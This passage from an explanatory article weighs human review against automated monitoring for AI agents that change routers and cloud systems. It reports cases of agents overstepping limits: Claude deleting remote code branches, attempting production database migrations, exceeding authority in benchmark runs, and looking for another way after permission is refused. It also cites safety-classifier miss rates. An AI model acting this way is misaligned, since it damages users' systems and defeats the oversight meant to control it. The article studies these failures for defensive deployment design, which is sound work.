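Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *CAGE* (2026) cites an independent stress test of auto mode with an 81% miss rate, though Yan notes that the test's prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

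Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and where each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A similar monitor for a router would need a record of which devices depend on each setting, because a click on Apply doesn't show this.

Screening is a useful addition to human review, particularly for the many small steps that nobody will read. It is less suitable as the only check on changes to a router, because Claude Code's classifier may not have access to the page where the agent clicks.

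### Whether agents keep to their task

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which Claude did something the user hadn't intended. In one case, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. In another, it tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager" because the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic also documented this behavior in the system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion.

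Asking a model what it would do is a poor test of whether it will ask for approval before acting. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on everyday tasks such as managing files and calendars. Every model chose to ask the user first less often when it did a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action for the same task. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting.

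On average, the models were 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points less likely to choose an irreversible action than a reversible one. This wide range is a reason not to rely on a model to avoid permanent deletions. Pochampally also cites AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Its tasks came from real cases of overreach, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

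Clear rules help a lot. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy, they scored 97.3% to 100% for making the right decision. An instruction such as "You may reserve addresses for printers. Ask before any other change" is therefore better than "be careful". It still needs a technical limit behind it, because *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that agents look for another way after a person refuses permission.

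### What a review is worth

In an invented example, a review costs $10 of someone's time. An unreviewed change causes an outage 2% of the time, and a review catches half of these failures. The value of a review is then:

```text
value of review = failure rate × share caught × cost of an outage
```

| Cost of an outage | Expected loss per 100 changes without review | Expected loss with review | Saving per change | Saving after paying for the review |
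|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $400 | $200 | $2 | −$8 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $200 | $190 |

Review prevents an average of $2 in outage losses per change when an outage costs $200, and $200 when an outage costs $20,000. Reviewing a change costs $10, so review pays for itself once an outage costs more than $1,000. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold would rise to about $3,700.

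Waiting for a reviewer also costs money if the office is already offline. Suppose the office loses $10 a minute and the reviewer takes 20 minutes to respond. The wait adds $200, which brings the cost of the review to $210. That is slightly more than the $200 the review saves on average when a failed change would cost $20,000. This can justify letting an agent try a reversible repair during an outage, but not a factory reset, which could turn a short outage into a long one.

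An agent's failure rate is usually unknown, and a good record may not narrow it down much. An agent with a 6% failure rate has about a 5% chance of making 50 changes without a failure. In the $20,000 case, review would save $600 per change at that failure rate, but only the $10 it costs if the rate were 0.1%. Fifty successful changes aren't enough to reliably distinguish between these two rates. A single average also hides differences between kinds of changes, since an agent may be reliable at naming devices but not at editing firewall rules.

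Average costs are misleading when one mistake could end the business, because the savings from successful changes can't make up for it. If each change had a 2% chance of destroying the only copy of a company's data, the company would have about a 13% chance of getting through 100 changes without losing the data. A review that caught half the mistakes would raise that chance to only 37%. The company needs a separate backup that someone has successfully restored, so that the same mistake causes an outage instead of a permanent loss.

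### Who answers for the result

Bilal and colleagues assign responsibility to the deployment owner, the organisation that decides to use the agent. The owner is responsible for the access it grants, the design of the checks, the monitoring and the recovery. This is sensible because the owner can change all of these and the agent can't be held to account. But this is a principle for running systems, and contracts and local law still determine who pays for an outage. An office whose IT supplier uses an agent should therefore settle who would pay before the first repair.

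Each device should have one person in the organisation who has authority over it and knows that they do. It isn't fair to blame an approver for the result if they only saw a request to click e10. Bilal and colleagues recommend separate log entries for accepted, modified, rejected and overridden proposals, and for emergency bypasses. With these entries, investigators can later tell whether someone approved a bad change or skipped the approval.

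Official rules are stricter for critical infrastructure than for an office router. The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or of supplies such as water and electricity. People must be able to oversee and stop such a system, although these duties don't apply yet. Bilal and colleagues point out that defining an obligation in a standard or official guidance doesn't show that meeting it works. An operator still has to test whether its reviewers can recognise a bad change in the time they have.

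### Ten common changes

The table below applies these arguments to a small office. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the same change can be more serious elsewhere. For example, renaming a device is harmless unless a script uses the name to find it.

"Agent alone" means that the agent records the old value, makes the change, runs a test and stops if the test fails. This label applies only if the agent's account can't make the riskier changes. On many home routers, the login that can reserve an address can also change the router's own address, so a person should approve every change on them, including the small ones.

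| Change | What a mistake could affect | How to undo it | Review needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a device in the router's list | Usually only the label | Enter the old name | Agent alone |
| Reserve an address for a printer | One or two devices | Remove the reservation and reconnect the printer | Agent alone, after checking that the address is free |
| Restart one of several identical cloud servers | Little, if the others can carry the load | Nothing to undo, but requests in progress may be lost | Agent alone, if the other servers pass a health check |
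| Change the DNS server that the router gives out | The whole office | Enter the old value, though devices may take hours to update | A person approves the values and the expected effect |
| Change a website's public DNS record | All visitors to the site | Restore the record and wait for stored copies to expire | A second person approves |
| Open a port to the internet | The security of a device and its data | Close the port, but copied data can't be recovered | A person who knows the service approves |
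| Give a cloud account more permissions | Potentially everything in the account | Remove the role, but actions already taken remain | A second person checks the exact role |
| Change the router's own address | The whole office and the management path | Timed rollback, or a person with a cable | A person approves and stays at the router |
| Update the router's firmware | The whole office | Install the old version, if the maker allows it | A person approves after making a backup and stays at the router |
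| Delete a cloud database | All its data, possibly including the backups | Restore a separate copy, if one exists | The agent may only propose it; a person tests a restored backup and deletes the database |
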